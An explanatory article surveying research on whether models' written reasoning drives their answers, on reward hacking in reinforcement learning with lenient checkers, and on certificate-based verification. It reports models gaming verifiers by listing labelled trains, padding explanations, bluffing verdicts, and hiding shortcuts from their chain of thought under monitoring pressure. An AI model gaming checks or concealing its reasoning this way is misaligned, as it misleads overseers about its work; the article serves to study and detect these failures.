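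To test whether these tasks needed written reasoning, Yu and colleagues trained separate models to answer immediately after the question, with all other settings unchanged. Compared with these models, the ones that wrote out reasoning were an average of 5.3 points less accurate on tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, but 18 points more accurate on tasks where at least one measure had ended high.

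This control makes it much less likely that the low scores come from models that find the answer early and then check it. If that were the usual explanation, removing the text should have reduced accuracy. The control directly shows that a model can learn these tasks without writing anything. It does not prove that the models trained to write ignored their own text, but that is the most natural interpretation given the truncation results as well.

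### Two ways to make the text matter

One remedy is to show the model good reasoning before reinforcement learning starts. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks, most of them algorithmic or logical puzzles, on which both measures had ended near zero. They had o3-mini, a stronger model, write solutions as if teaching a student, and trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate the reasoning but not the final answers. Then they ran the same reinforcement learning as before.

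| Examples imitated first | Causal importance after training | Sufficiency after training |
|---|---|---|
| none | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18 to 0.28 | about 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy leveled off at about 30% without the examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples. Written steps were therefore useful on these tasks, but the outcome reward had not led the model to discover them. In the ScaleLogic experiments, imitation alone had halved accuracy on other benchmarks. Yu and colleagues used imitation only to prepare the model for reinforcement learning, and they measured its effect on the same eight tasks.

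The other remedy, which needs no expert examples, adds one of the two measures to the outcome reward. A response then gets a higher reward if its answer depends on the written reasoning, or if a second model can recover the answer from that reasoning. Rewarding either measure generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same. On tasks where the model started with almost no correct answers, the extra reward did not reliably improve accuracy, because it contains no information about how to solve the problem.

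A model can earn a reward for sufficiency by copying the question into its chain of thought. The second model then has the question both times and gives the same answer. Yu and colleagues therefore also scored the chains after removing any paraphrase of the question, and sufficiency still improved. They report no similar test for causal importance. A model could in principle raise that score by writing text that keeps its early answers uncertain, even if the text contains no useful reasoning.

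### Problems too long to solve in one pass

The models in these experiments were small, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and Yu and colleagues looked for tasks on which Qwen2.5-3B already had some success. A model that gets some answers right before it is trained to reason may already have a shortcut, which training can then strengthen. The figure of 19 tasks in 40 is therefore not an estimate of how often a large model's answer to a hard problem is independent of its reasoning.

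On hard enough problems, a model should have to use the text it writes. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Each layer can use only the results of the layer below, so a single pass allows only a limited number of sequential steps. To do more, the model has to write something down and read it back in the next pass. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend monitoring what models write for signs of intended misbehavior. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, cite that paper for the argument that long enough sequential reasoning must pass through the chain of thought. To quantify this, they define "opaque serial depth" as the length of the longest computation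 a model can do without readable intermediate steps.

Some long problems don't have to be solved step by step. A network can check 1,000 statements for a false one all at once, because no check depends on another. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied a problem in which each step depends on the one before. The network is given a list of rearrangements of five objects, drawn from a set of 60, and must find the single rearrangement that results from doing them all in order. Known results about circuits imply that, for long enough lists, a network limited to a fixed number of passes does no better than guessing, which succeeds one time in 60.

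He and colleagues trained small transformers on lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements. Models that wrote the running result after each item solved lists of every length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased this text before the answer. Models trained without written steps solved short lists but failed once the list was too long for their number of layers. This failure is stronger evidence than the erasure result that long lists require written steps, because these models could have learned during training to do without them.

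The team also erased the chains of thought that open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters wrote for MATH-500 and AIME problems, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 points. Nobody had trained these models to answer directly, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliarity of doing so. Still, losses this large are very different from what Yu and colleagues found on their low-scoring tasks.

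The answer may depend on the text of a chain without depending on its argument. Shuffling the sentences of a chain did not reduce accuracy, even though a proof in random order is no longer a derivation. Shuffling the individual tokens was as harmful as erasing them. When He and colleagues kept only the beginning of a chain, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer. So when a model gives its final answer, it may only need to find the result in what it has already written. The sequential work happens while the model writes the chain, and the proofs by He and colleagues do not require that chain to be faithful or even readable.

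The argument also depends on the network's design. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", a technique for reasoning outside the written sequence. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) quotes a reply from OpenAI's chief scientist that the depth of computation in the company's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The paper estimates that depth has grown slowly in models with public weights. But designs that pass internal states forward instead of words could increase it greatly, and a model built that way could carry out a long derivation without writing any of it down.

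### Penalizing what a model writes

Training can also weaken the link between a model's reasoning and its behavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a reward-hacking penalty to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of these shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

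*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. The run was small and was not part of any production model. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26% during training. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, unmentioned ones became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run without the penalty on written reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty is the likely cause, though this is based on only one pair of runs.

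Anyone reading the chains of thought from the first run would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest. Google cites this case as a reason not to penalize what models write in their reasoning. The risk of being misled is greatest when the reward depends on how the reasoning looks. Reasoning that only looks right is less likely to pass a solver that tests whether each step follows from the premises, but a model can still write valid steps that have nothing to do with its answer.

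A model's reasoning can become misleading even when no penalty targets its content. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained open models in settings where they could cheat, and added a KL penalty, a common reinforcement learning term that discourages a model from drifting far from its original behavior. The model still learned to cheat, but its chain of thought described an attempt to solve the problem properly. One plausible explanation is that honest-sounding reasoning was closer to what the original model would have written, so it was penalized less.

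### Tracing an inference inside the network

Because the written reasoning can mislead, some researchers examine the network's internal computation, mainly through activation patching. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one detail and have different correct answers, then copy an internal value from the first run into the second. If the second answer moves toward the first, that value carries information that affects the answer.

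Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, used this method on GPT-2 Medium, a model with 345 million parameters. The prompt was a syllogism such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", and the test was whether the model gave a higher probability to C than to B. They found a circuit, or group of components, that works in stages:

1. Early layers favor B, because the prompt has already continued "all A are" with "B".
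2. Other components detect that B occurs in both premises.
3. One attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, uses this to lower the probability of B.
4. Later heads copy C to the end of the prompt, and C becomes the more probable answer.

Disabling the circuit made performance worse, and keeping the circuit while disabling all other attention heads restored it. Kim and colleagues describe the process as error correction, which they note differs from applying a rule of inference. The difference could matter on an invalid argument. "All A are B" and "All C are B" don't imply that all A are C, but suppressing the repeated term, B, would again leave C as the most likely answer. Kim and colleagues tested only valid forms, so their results don't show whether the model makes this mistake.

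The circuit had limits even on valid forms. The model reached at least 60% accuracy on four of the 15 valid forms, and the circuit was both necessary and sufficient on all four. On one of the others, the model was right only 4% of the time. When real words replaced the letters, the circuit was still necessary but not always sufficient. It could not restore performance on arguments with false premises, such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond. Therefore, all pilots are blond." Changing the subject of the syllogism should not affect the choice between the two completions, but it changed the model's preference by about 300% with words, compared with only 0.35% with letters. World knowledge was interfering with an inference whose validity depends only on form.

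*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied newer models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. One of its prompts states "A is True" and "B is False", defines C as "not A or not B", and asks for the value of C, which is true. Changing B to true makes C false. The models had to answer without a chain of thought.

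In all four models, the facts had most of their effect in the early layers, the definition in the middle layers and the question in the late ones. This order held even when the definition came before the facts in the prompt. Information collected at the last token of each part, and certain attention heads attended from the definition or the question to the words "True" and "False". In the two Qwen3 models, disabling these heads reduced accuracy much more than disabling heads with no identified role. The roles were harder to separate in Llama-3.1-8B, and Mistral-7B got much worse even when Chen and colleagues disabled heads at random.

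The analysis shows where the model fetches the values of A and B but not how it combines them. Chen and colleagues did not work out what the MLP layers compute. These layers process each position separately and may be where the model turns "not A or not B" into "true". The team also analyzed only prompts that a model answered correctly in both versions, which was about 75% of prompts for Qwen3-8B but fewer than 40% for Llama when the facts came first. The findings therefore cover only successful reasoning.

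Studies like these can show that a particular component affected the answer on the prompts tested, which is evidence about the model's actual computation that checking the text cannot provide. The studies cannot show that the computation is sound, because that requires knowing what it does on every input of the relevant kind. A problem with two facts has only four combinations of true and false, so running the model on all four would show how it answers them without examining its internals. An internal explanation would be most valuable for problems with too many cases to test, but Chen and colleagues studied chains of only one or two inferences.

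## Detecting false rules by renaming the objects

Tracing an inference inside a network requires access to its weights, which companies rarely share for their strongest models. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) introduced a test in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* that needs only a model's output. They ask the model for a general rule, rename the objects in the problem, and check whether the rule still works. They found that several models listed the correct answers instead of finding a rule. A more lenient checker accepts such lists.

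### Learning a rule from labeled trains

In most of the tasks in earlier sections, a model is given rules and has to work out what follows from them. In inductive rule learning, the model is given examples and has to find the rule. Examples cannot prove a general rule, because a new example could contradict it, but a program can check whether a proposed rule labels every given example correctly.

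*SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025) had already introduced SLR-Bench, a collection of 19,000 such tasks. Each task describes trains by features of their cars, such as color and length, and labels every train "eastbound" or "westbound". The model has to write a rule that identifies the eastbound trains, using Prolog, a programming language based on logic.

Like ScaleLogic, the generator starts with the solution, a hidden rule. It then creates trains at random, labels each one eastbound or westbound by that rule, and stops when it has enough of both. The tasks have 20 difficulty levels, and higher levels have longer rules and more trains. On the first five levels, the eastbound and westbound trains differ only in the attributes that the rule mentions, which makes the pattern easier to spot. From level 6, the trains vary freely, and a language model writes 30% of the hidden rules.

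Training Llama-3.1-8B on these tasks to imitate the hidden rules raised its accuracy from 7% to 54% on levels 6 to 10, and from 0% to 5% on the five hardest levels. Its scores on several other reasoning benchmarks also rose, mostly by a few points, whereas imitation had lowered such scores in the ScaleLogic experiment.

The SLR-Bench checker runs a model's rule instead of comparing it with the hidden rule, because many differently written rules can be equally correct. The model's rule passes if, together with the facts about the trains, it entails "eastbound" for every eastbound train and for no westbound train.

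Helff, Delfosse and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this check with two trains. Train0 has a red car, car0, and is eastbound. Train1 has a blue car, car1, and is westbound. A genuine rule is

eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).

The sign ":-" means "if", so this reads "a train T is eastbound if it has a car C and C is red". A model can also write

eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).

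This output just repeats the labels. It passes because it entails that train0 is eastbound and does not entail that train1 is, but it cannot predict the direction of a third train.

SLR-Bench's prompt requires a rule with an "if" part, so a format check would catch a bare list of trains but not a disguised one. On one task, GPT-5 wrote a rule of the form "a train is eastbound if it has car0_1, or …, or car10_1". Each car belongs to only one train, so naming a car identifies its train. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded concealment. A simpler explanation is that the model put its list in the required format. The output alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

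### Why a rule survives renaming and a list does not

Isomorphic Perturbation Testing renames the objects in a problem using a bijection Φ, so every train and car gets a new name and no two objects get the same one. Words for attributes, such as "red", stay the same. In the example, Φ turns train0, car0, train1 and car1 into t1, c1, t2 and c2. The checker applies Φ to the facts and labels but not to the model's output, then runs that output on the renamed problem.

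| Model's output | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| "A train is eastbound if it has a red car." | passes | passes |
| "Train0 is eastbound." | passes | fails |

The genuine rule still holds after renaming because entailment does not depend on the objects' names. If B and H entail a label e, then Φ(B) and Φ(H) entail Φ(e). The converse also holds, because Φ can be reversed. Renaming does not change a rule that contains no object names, so Φ(H) = H, and H gives each renamed train the label it had before.

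A list contains names, so Φ(H) differs from H. The renamed list, "t1 is eastbound", would pass, but the checker still uses the old list, which refers to train0, and the new problem has no train with that name.

The new names must not appear in the original problem. Swapping the names of two eastbound trains is also a one-to-one renaming, but a rule that only lists the eastbound trains would still pass the test. The test's designer must also decide which words are arbitrary names and which are part of the content. If a railway sent east every train pulled by one particular locomotive, the correct rule would have to name that locomotive, and a test that renamed it would wrongly reject the rule.

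The lenient checker uses only the original names, and the strict checker uses the new names. An output that passes the lenient checker but fails the strict one is a false positive of the lenient checker.

### Which models write lists

Helff and colleagues gave each model one attempt at 1,000 tasks, 50 from each level. The models they class as not trained with RLVR, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral 3 family, wrote no lists. GPT-5-mini wrote none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high (83 in the paper's results table). Together, the models wrote 40 lists on the ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. One small model, GPT-5 Nano, wrote 368 of these, but nearly all the other models' lists were also on the harder levels.

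Lists can reverse a ranking of models. On the hardest five levels, adding the lists to the outputs that pass the strict checker gives the score each model would get from the lenient one:

| Model | Strict checker | Lists, out of 250 tasks | Lenient checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 68% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 184 | 77% |

The link to RLVR is less certain than it looks from the counts, because Helff and colleagues had to infer how companies trained their closed models. The training of the open OLMo models is known. OLMo-3 7B and 32B were both trained with RLVR and wrote no lists. OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more of the same training, wrote 13. This is consistent with longer training making the trick more likely, but 13 lists in 1,000 tasks is weak evidence.

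AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, kept by the group behind the test, covers more than 50 models and settings. Several reasoning models wrote no lists, including GPT-5.4 Mini, Kimi-K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, while the older o3 Mini wrote 140. Gemini 3 Flash's overall accuracy is 80.8%, close to GPT-5's 81.8%. More effort does not always produce more lists. GPT-5 Nano wrote 70, 368 and 325 at low, medium and high effort, and GPT-OSS 120B wrote 4, 57 and 11. A model that wrote no lists may have been trained with stricter checkers, or it may never have found the trick during training.

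### Training with each checker

To test whether the checker causes the lists, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on SLR-Bench with the same settings for about 500 steps each. They rewarded one copy using the lenient checker and the other using the strict one, and recorded both checkers' scores for each copy.

In the lenient run, the two scores rose together until about step 250. Then the lenient score kept climbing while the strict score leveled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. In the strict run, the two scores stayed together throughout.

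This is much better evidence than the comparison of commercial models, because the two runs differed only in the checker. But it comes from one small model and one kind of task. Helff and colleagues leave open whether larger models would behave the same way and whether similar shortcuts arise in mathematics or causal reasoning.

### A list that survives renaming

A model can also list trains without naming them, by describing each one through its attributes. Suppose there are four trains with one car each:

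| Train | Color | Length | Wall | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| train0 | red | short | railing | eastbound |
| train1 | blue | long | railing | eastbound |
| train2 | red | long | full | westbound |
| train3 | blue | short | full | westbound |

The hidden rule is that trains with a railing go east. A model might instead write "a train is eastbound if it has a car that is red and short, or a car that is blue and long". The first half describes train0 and the second describes train1. The output passes both checkers because it contains no object names, but it is still a list of individual trains and fails on a new one. If the fifth train has a short green car with a railing, it is eastbound under the hidden rule but not under the model's rule.

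Passing the renaming test therefore shows only that an output does not depend on object names, not that the model found the pattern. The strict training run has the same limit. Lists that describe objects instead of naming them pass both checkers, so the model could have learned to write them without creating a gap between the two scores.

A limit on rule length would also exclude the described list, which needs four conditions where the hidden rule needs one. Such a limit fits SLR-Bench, where the task is to find the shortest correct rule. The output could also be tested on new trains, since the generator has the hidden rule and can label any number of them. This would catch most described lists, but a false rule could still agree with the hidden one on every train tried.

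A rule that passes the renaming test can still be wrong. In the two-train example, "it has a red car" and "it has a car that is not blue" both fit the labels before and after renaming, but they classify a train with a single green car differently. Neither rule is an error of inference, because the two examples are not enough to determine which rule is meant.

The strict checker is still a clear improvement, and it takes almost no compute to run. SLR-Bench now supplies both checkers and gives the strict one the standard name, "validation_program", according to AIML-TUDA's demo page, *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*.

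### Padded explanations

The train problems use the strict checker's verdicts as the ground truth, although it accepts some false rules. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can compute the true score exactly. A model has to explain why an access policy allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested, with 124,416 possible combinations. A program can run the policy on all of them to work out which features determined a decision.

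A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values fixes the decision, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if it stops being sufficient when any feature is removed. The true score combines two quantities. Precision, P, is the share of the cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient set. Recall, R, is the share of a single minimal set that the explanation covers, taking whichever set it covers best. Apart from small penalties for excess length or a wrong decision,

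true score = 2PR / (P + R)

Arunkumar and colleagues then built seven kinds of flawed checker. One rewards an explanation only for citing a sufficient set, meaning feature values that, together with the policy, entail the decision. Adding premises to a valid argument never makes it invalid, so a model can cite irrelevant features without losing reward. Late in training, one explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. The flawed checker gave it 1.00. The explanation's precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, so its true score was 2 × 0.375 / 1.375, or about 0.55.

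The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps with each checker, starting from a version whose average true score was 0.731. They scored the trained models on 96 requests under policies not used in training. Where the table has two figures, they come from two runs with different random seeds.

| Checker used in training | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| sufficiency only | 0.667, 0.639 |
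| recall only | 0.692 |
| right decision only | 0.714 |
| random errors on 5% of features | 0.821 |
| random errors on 15% of features | 0.678, 0.648 |
| random errors on 30% of features | 0.641 |
| policy with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| related features lumped together | 0.844, 0.806 |
| language model as judge | 0.865 |

In the first sufficiency run, the flawed checker's score ended at 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Anyone watching only the reward would have thought that training was going well. The model cited more features, from an average of 6.0 at the start to 7.5 at the end, but its explanations became shorter, so a length limit would not have prevented this. The recall-only checker also ignores irrelevant features, and the model exploited it in the same way.

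The checker that tested only the decision failed differently. Almost every explanation stated the right decision, so on 137 of the 150 steps, all eight responses to a request earned the same reward and the model learned nothing.

The checker with a missing rule did no clear harm, even though it scored explanations far too low. Under GRPO, a checker can give every response the wrong score and still train a model well if it ranks the responses correctly.

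### Auditing a checker before training

Because ranking matters so much, Arunkumar and colleagues measure how well the checker ranks explanations before they train anything. They write explanations of known quality for 60 requests, including some that are faithful, some that are incomplete, some padded with every feature, and some that give only the decision. They then run the checker on pairs with different true scores. The "selection error" is the share of these pairs in which the checker ranks the worse explanation higher, with ties counting as half.

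The decision-only checker had a selection error of 0.504, no better than chance, while the sufficiency checker had an error of 0.208. Dropping one rule from the policy gave an error of at most 0.042, depending on the rule.

The audit also records whether a checker scores explanations too high or too low on average. In the original experiment, checkers that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low with the same amount of ranking error. Scores that are too high can teach the model a bad habit, while the main effect of low scores is that good work goes unrewarded.

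The audit predicted the effect of training with the language-model judge better than the researchers' intuition did. The judge gave the untrained model's explanations an average score of 0.884, when their true average was 0.731, so the researchers expected reward hacking. But the selection error measured in the audit was only 0.090, and training with the judge did no measurable harm. This result comes from a single run with one judge, and a later section covers attacks that do fool learned graders.

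An audit can find only the errors that its examples trigger. This audit included padded explanations, so it could reveal that the sufficiency checker ignores padding. To find the flaw in the lenient train checker, someone would have had to think to submit a list.

### Which results held up

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different training software and two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-3.5-mini. In all 10 comparisons, the sufficiency checker led to a lower true score than the exact checker, and the difference exceeded two standard errors in seven of them. The padding and the greater harm from lenient checkers also recurred every time.

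The size of the damage did not replicate. Training with the sufficiency checker originally scored 0.218 points lower than training with the exact checker, but in the repeats the gap was between 0.017 and 0.096. The researchers tested several explanations, including the number of trained parameters, the numerical precision and the amount of training, and none accounted for the difference. The formula they had fitted to predict damage from the audit also needed very different constants. Researchers can therefore use the audit as a warning that a checker is dangerous, but not to predict how much harm the checker will do.

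A model may also need some skill before it can exploit a checker. Phi-3.5-mini showed no clear damage at first, but lost 0.087 points when training started from a better-trained version of the model.

The experiment provides little evidence about harder or more realistic work. The trained models had at most about 4 billion parameters. The team also adapted 14 real access policies, on which the audit gave similar readings, but those policies were so easy to explain that the models had little to learn from training, and no checker did measurable damage. On five of these policies, the padding model from the first experiment had the highest average score of any version (0.779, against 0.728 for the untrained model), although the differences were within the margin of error. Real requests often had short reasons that a model could cover by citing nearly everything, so the padding did not show in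 the combined score.

### When checker errors are harmless

An earlier section showed that if a checker accepts a fraction f of wrong answers and rejects a fraction n of right ones, the difference that drives learning is 1 − f − n. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, call this difference J and derive how it affects training with GRPO. If p is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer to a question, then p changes over time at the rate

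dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J and the minus sign is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out, and noise affects only how long that takes. If J is zero, the model drifts. If J is below zero, wrong answers take over.

Training Qwen2.5-3B on programming tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards confirmed that learning reverses when J crosses zero. But real training stops after a fixed time, so slower learning can mean a worse model. Gupta and Joshi cite figures from this experiment in which the model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were correct programs being rejected and 14.6 when most were wrong programs being accepted.

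The equation treats all wrong answers alike, so it does not account for changes in the share that are lists. Suppose a checker accepts every correct rule and every list but rejects all other wrong answers. If 1% of a model's wrong answers are lists, f is 0.01 and J is 0.99, which looks nearly perfect. If training then raises the share of lists to 90%, J falls to 0.1. Measuring J only at the start of training would miss this drop.

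Rad and colleagues also show that when several correct answers earn the same reward, the one that was most probable at the start displaces the others. The lenient checker rewards a list as much as a genuine rule, so the two should compete in the same way. On a hard task, where the model seldom finds the rule, the list may well be the more probable answer at the start. This could explain why lists cluster on the harder levels, although the analysis treats each question separately and a real network learns from all of them at once.

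Some systematic errors stay harmless because a model cannot exploit them with one general strategy. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* tracked three families of models trained on incomplete code tests, and the share of wrong programs that passed did not grow in any of them. This is probably because a mistake that passes one problem's tests rarely helps with the next problem, whereas writing a list works on every train task. Close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that a test audit had flagged before training. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of the wrongly accepted programs.

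Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when a rising reward hides falling correctness. They assume a checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let p now be the probability that the checker accepts a response, and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The reward depends on p alone, while the probability of a correct response is p(1 − q). If p rises from 0.50 to 0.70 while q rises from 0.10 to 0.40, the reward goes up but correctness falls from 0.45 to 0.42. In general, correctness is falling whenever

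p · (dq/dt) > (1 − q) · (dp/dt)

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift toward wrong ones, and the right side is the correctness gained from more acceptances. This shift can reinforce itself because accepted errors influence each update in proportion to their share of accepted responses.

Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect these errors from the training record alone, even if it includes every prompt, response, reward and update. Because training uses only the checker's verdicts, the record would look the same whether all the accepted responses were correct or some were wrong. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking correct responses. That guarantee requires outside information, such as an audit that reveals whether some of the accepted responses are correct. In their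 experiments, including one with a language model, a correction based on such audits reduced accepted errors and raised correctness.

The renaming test provides outside information of this kind because it requires a correct rule to work whatever the trains are called, which the lenient checker does not. But the proof also applies to the strict checker, which wrongly accepts described lists. No record of training with that checker alone could reveal this error.

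## Answers that come with a certificate, and verdicts that have none

A lenient checker, such as the one that accepts lists of trains, needs an audit because wrong answers can pass it. For some problems, a model can supply a certificate, which is extra output that proves its answer. If the checker requires a valid certificate, there is no need to trust the model. Many problems, however, have certificates for only one of two verdicts. One failing input proves that a program has a bug, but passing tests do not prove that it has none. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies what happens when reinforcement learning rewards a verdict that the checker cannot test. Depending on the rewards, the model may stop looking for bugs and call every program correct.

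### Proving a greatest common divisor

Suppose a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53. Two facts prove this. First, 53 divides both numbers, since 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53. Second, any number that divides both also divides their difference, 212 − 159 = 53, so no common divisor can be greater than 53. The proof holds even if the model guessed the answer.

The certificate is a pair of integers, u and v, and the checker tests whether the claimed greatest common divisor of a and b divides both numbers and equals u·a + v·b. For 212 and 159, whose greatest common divisor is 53, the pair is 1 and −1. For 46 and 39, whose greatest common divisor is 1, it is −11 and 13, since −11 × 46 + 13 × 39 = 1. A wrong answer fails the check whatever pair comes with it. For 212 and 159, a claim of 51 fails because 51 does not divide 212, and a claim of 1 fails because u·212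 + v·159 is always a multiple of 53.

### Models trained to prove their answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, call a model self-proving if it usually gives a correct answer and then convinces a fixed checker that the answer is correct. The checker may simply read a certificate, as above, or it may put several rounds of questions to the model, which computer scientists call an interactive proof. Its designer has to prove two things about it, both of which hold for every input:

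- **Completeness:** some prover can always convince the checker of the correct answer.
- **Soundness:** no prover, however powerful, can convince the checker of a wrong answer with probability greater than a small number s.

The guarantee about the model itself holds only on average. If the checker accepts the model's answers on a share β of inputs from some distribution, then at least a share β − s of the model's answers to inputs from that distribution are correct. For greatest common divisors s is zero, so an accepted answer is certainly right, even if the input is unlike anything in the training data. On such an input, though, the model may fail to prove anything. A rejected answer is unproved but may still be correct.

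Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. In one method, the model imitated correct answers with valid certificates. In another, it used reinforcement learning, writing its own certificates and learning only from those the checker accepted. In a third, it again imitated correct answers and certificates, but the examples first showed some steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to compute the certificate.

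| Training | Right answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| answers only | 99.8% | none |
| imitation of certificates | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| imitation, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| imitation with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain imitation, the model gave the right divisor on 98.8% of inputs but backed it with a valid certificate on only 60.3%, a gap of 38.5 percentage points. Finding the answer was evidently easier for it than proving it. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap slowly, in a run that took more than a month on one GPU. The run had to start from a model that could already prove some of its answers, because a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. The models trained on intermediate steps proved more answers than they could have by carrying out only as many steps as their examples showed, so they had learned more than how to copy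 the algorithm.

Amit and colleagues describe RLVR as an implementation of their reinforcement method. The two differ in practice when the RLVR checker compares answers with a key, because a user with a new question has no key and cannot run that check. Anyone can check a certificate, but someone must first write a sound checker for each kind of problem, and current methods also need a separate model for each kind.

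Later work loosens the first requirement and gives up some of the guarantee. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) studies how to learn a checker for reasoning steps instead of writing one by hand. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the checker is a person, who can misjudge the evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026) has ordinary language models play both roles. The formal guarantees then no longer apply, so experiments have to test whether accepted answers are more reliable.

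### Certificates for both verdicts in Datalog

The main task in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments uses Datalog, a language of facts and if–then rules. The model must decide whether a goal can be derived from the facts. In this small example, the facts are p1 and p2 and the goal is p4. The two problems differ in one condition of one rule.

| | Derivable | Underivable |
|---|---|---|
| First rule | If p1 and p2, then p3. | If p1 and p2, then p3. |
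| Second rule | If p3, then p4. | If p6, then p4. |
| Third rule | If p6, then p5. | If p6, then p5. |
| Certificate | Proof: p1 and p2 are facts, p3 follows from them, and p4 follows from p3. | Closure: p1, p2, p3. |

A proof certifies that the goal is derivable, and the checker verifies each step. The certificate that a goal is not derivable is a closure, which is a list of everything that can be derived. The checker confirms that the list contains the facts, that no rule leads from items on the list to an item off it, and that the goal is not on the list. In the example, the first rule leads only to p3, which is on the list, and the other two rules need p6, which is not. The rules therefore can't derive anything outside the list, including the goal, p4.

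A closure is also a counterexample, like the one that refuted the inference about Alex. If p1, p2 and p3 are true and everything else is false, all the facts and rules are true but the goal is false, so the premises do not entail it.

Few problems are this convenient. In first-order logic, every entailment has a finite proof, but no kind of certificate that a program can check covers every failure of entailment. Similarly, one test can prove that a program has a bug, but even a thousand passing tests can't prove that it is correct. One item in the experiments is a function for the n-th term of an arithmetic progression that starts at a and grows by d each time. The correct version computes a + (n − 1)·d, and the buggy one computes a + (n − 2)·d. With a = 1, n = 5 and d = 2, the first returns 9 and the second returns 7, which proves the bug. Proving that a function is correct would take a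 formal proof, as a later section explains.

### When a bluff pays more than an attempt

In the code task, the model sees a short Python function and answers either CORRECT or BUGGY with a counterexample. CORRECT always earns a reward of b. BUGGY earns r if the counterexample works and nothing if it doesn't. On a buggy program, the model can therefore bluff by answering CORRECT and earn b. An honest attempt earns pr on average, where p is the rate at which the model's counterexamples work.

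Setting b to zero would not help. No answer about a correct program would then be rewarded, and only BUGGY could be rewarded on a buggy program, so training would never favor answering CORRECT.

GRPO turns this comparison into a direction for training. Take n responses to one buggy program, of which k are bluffs and the rest attempts. The expected mean reward is

m = [k·b + (n − k)·pr] / n

Bottman and Oblomkov use a version of GRPO that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. The expected advantages are therefore

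bluff: b − m = (n − k)/n · (b − pr)

attempt: pr − m = k/n · (pr − b)

Whatever the mix of responses, training favors the attempts if pr is greater than b and the bluffs if it is smaller. Honest verdicts should survive when

pr/b > 1

Suppose p is 0.66 and b is 0.5. For an attempt to be worth more than a bluff, the reward r for a valid certificate must exceed 0.5/0.66, or about 0.76. If r is 0.7, an attempt is worth 0.462. In a group of eight with four bluffs, each bluff then has an expected advantage of +0.019 and each attempt −0.019. The difference is small, but it favors bluffing in every mixed group. If r is 1, an attempt is worth 0.66, and the expected advantages in the same group become −0.08 for a bluff and +0.08 for an attempt.

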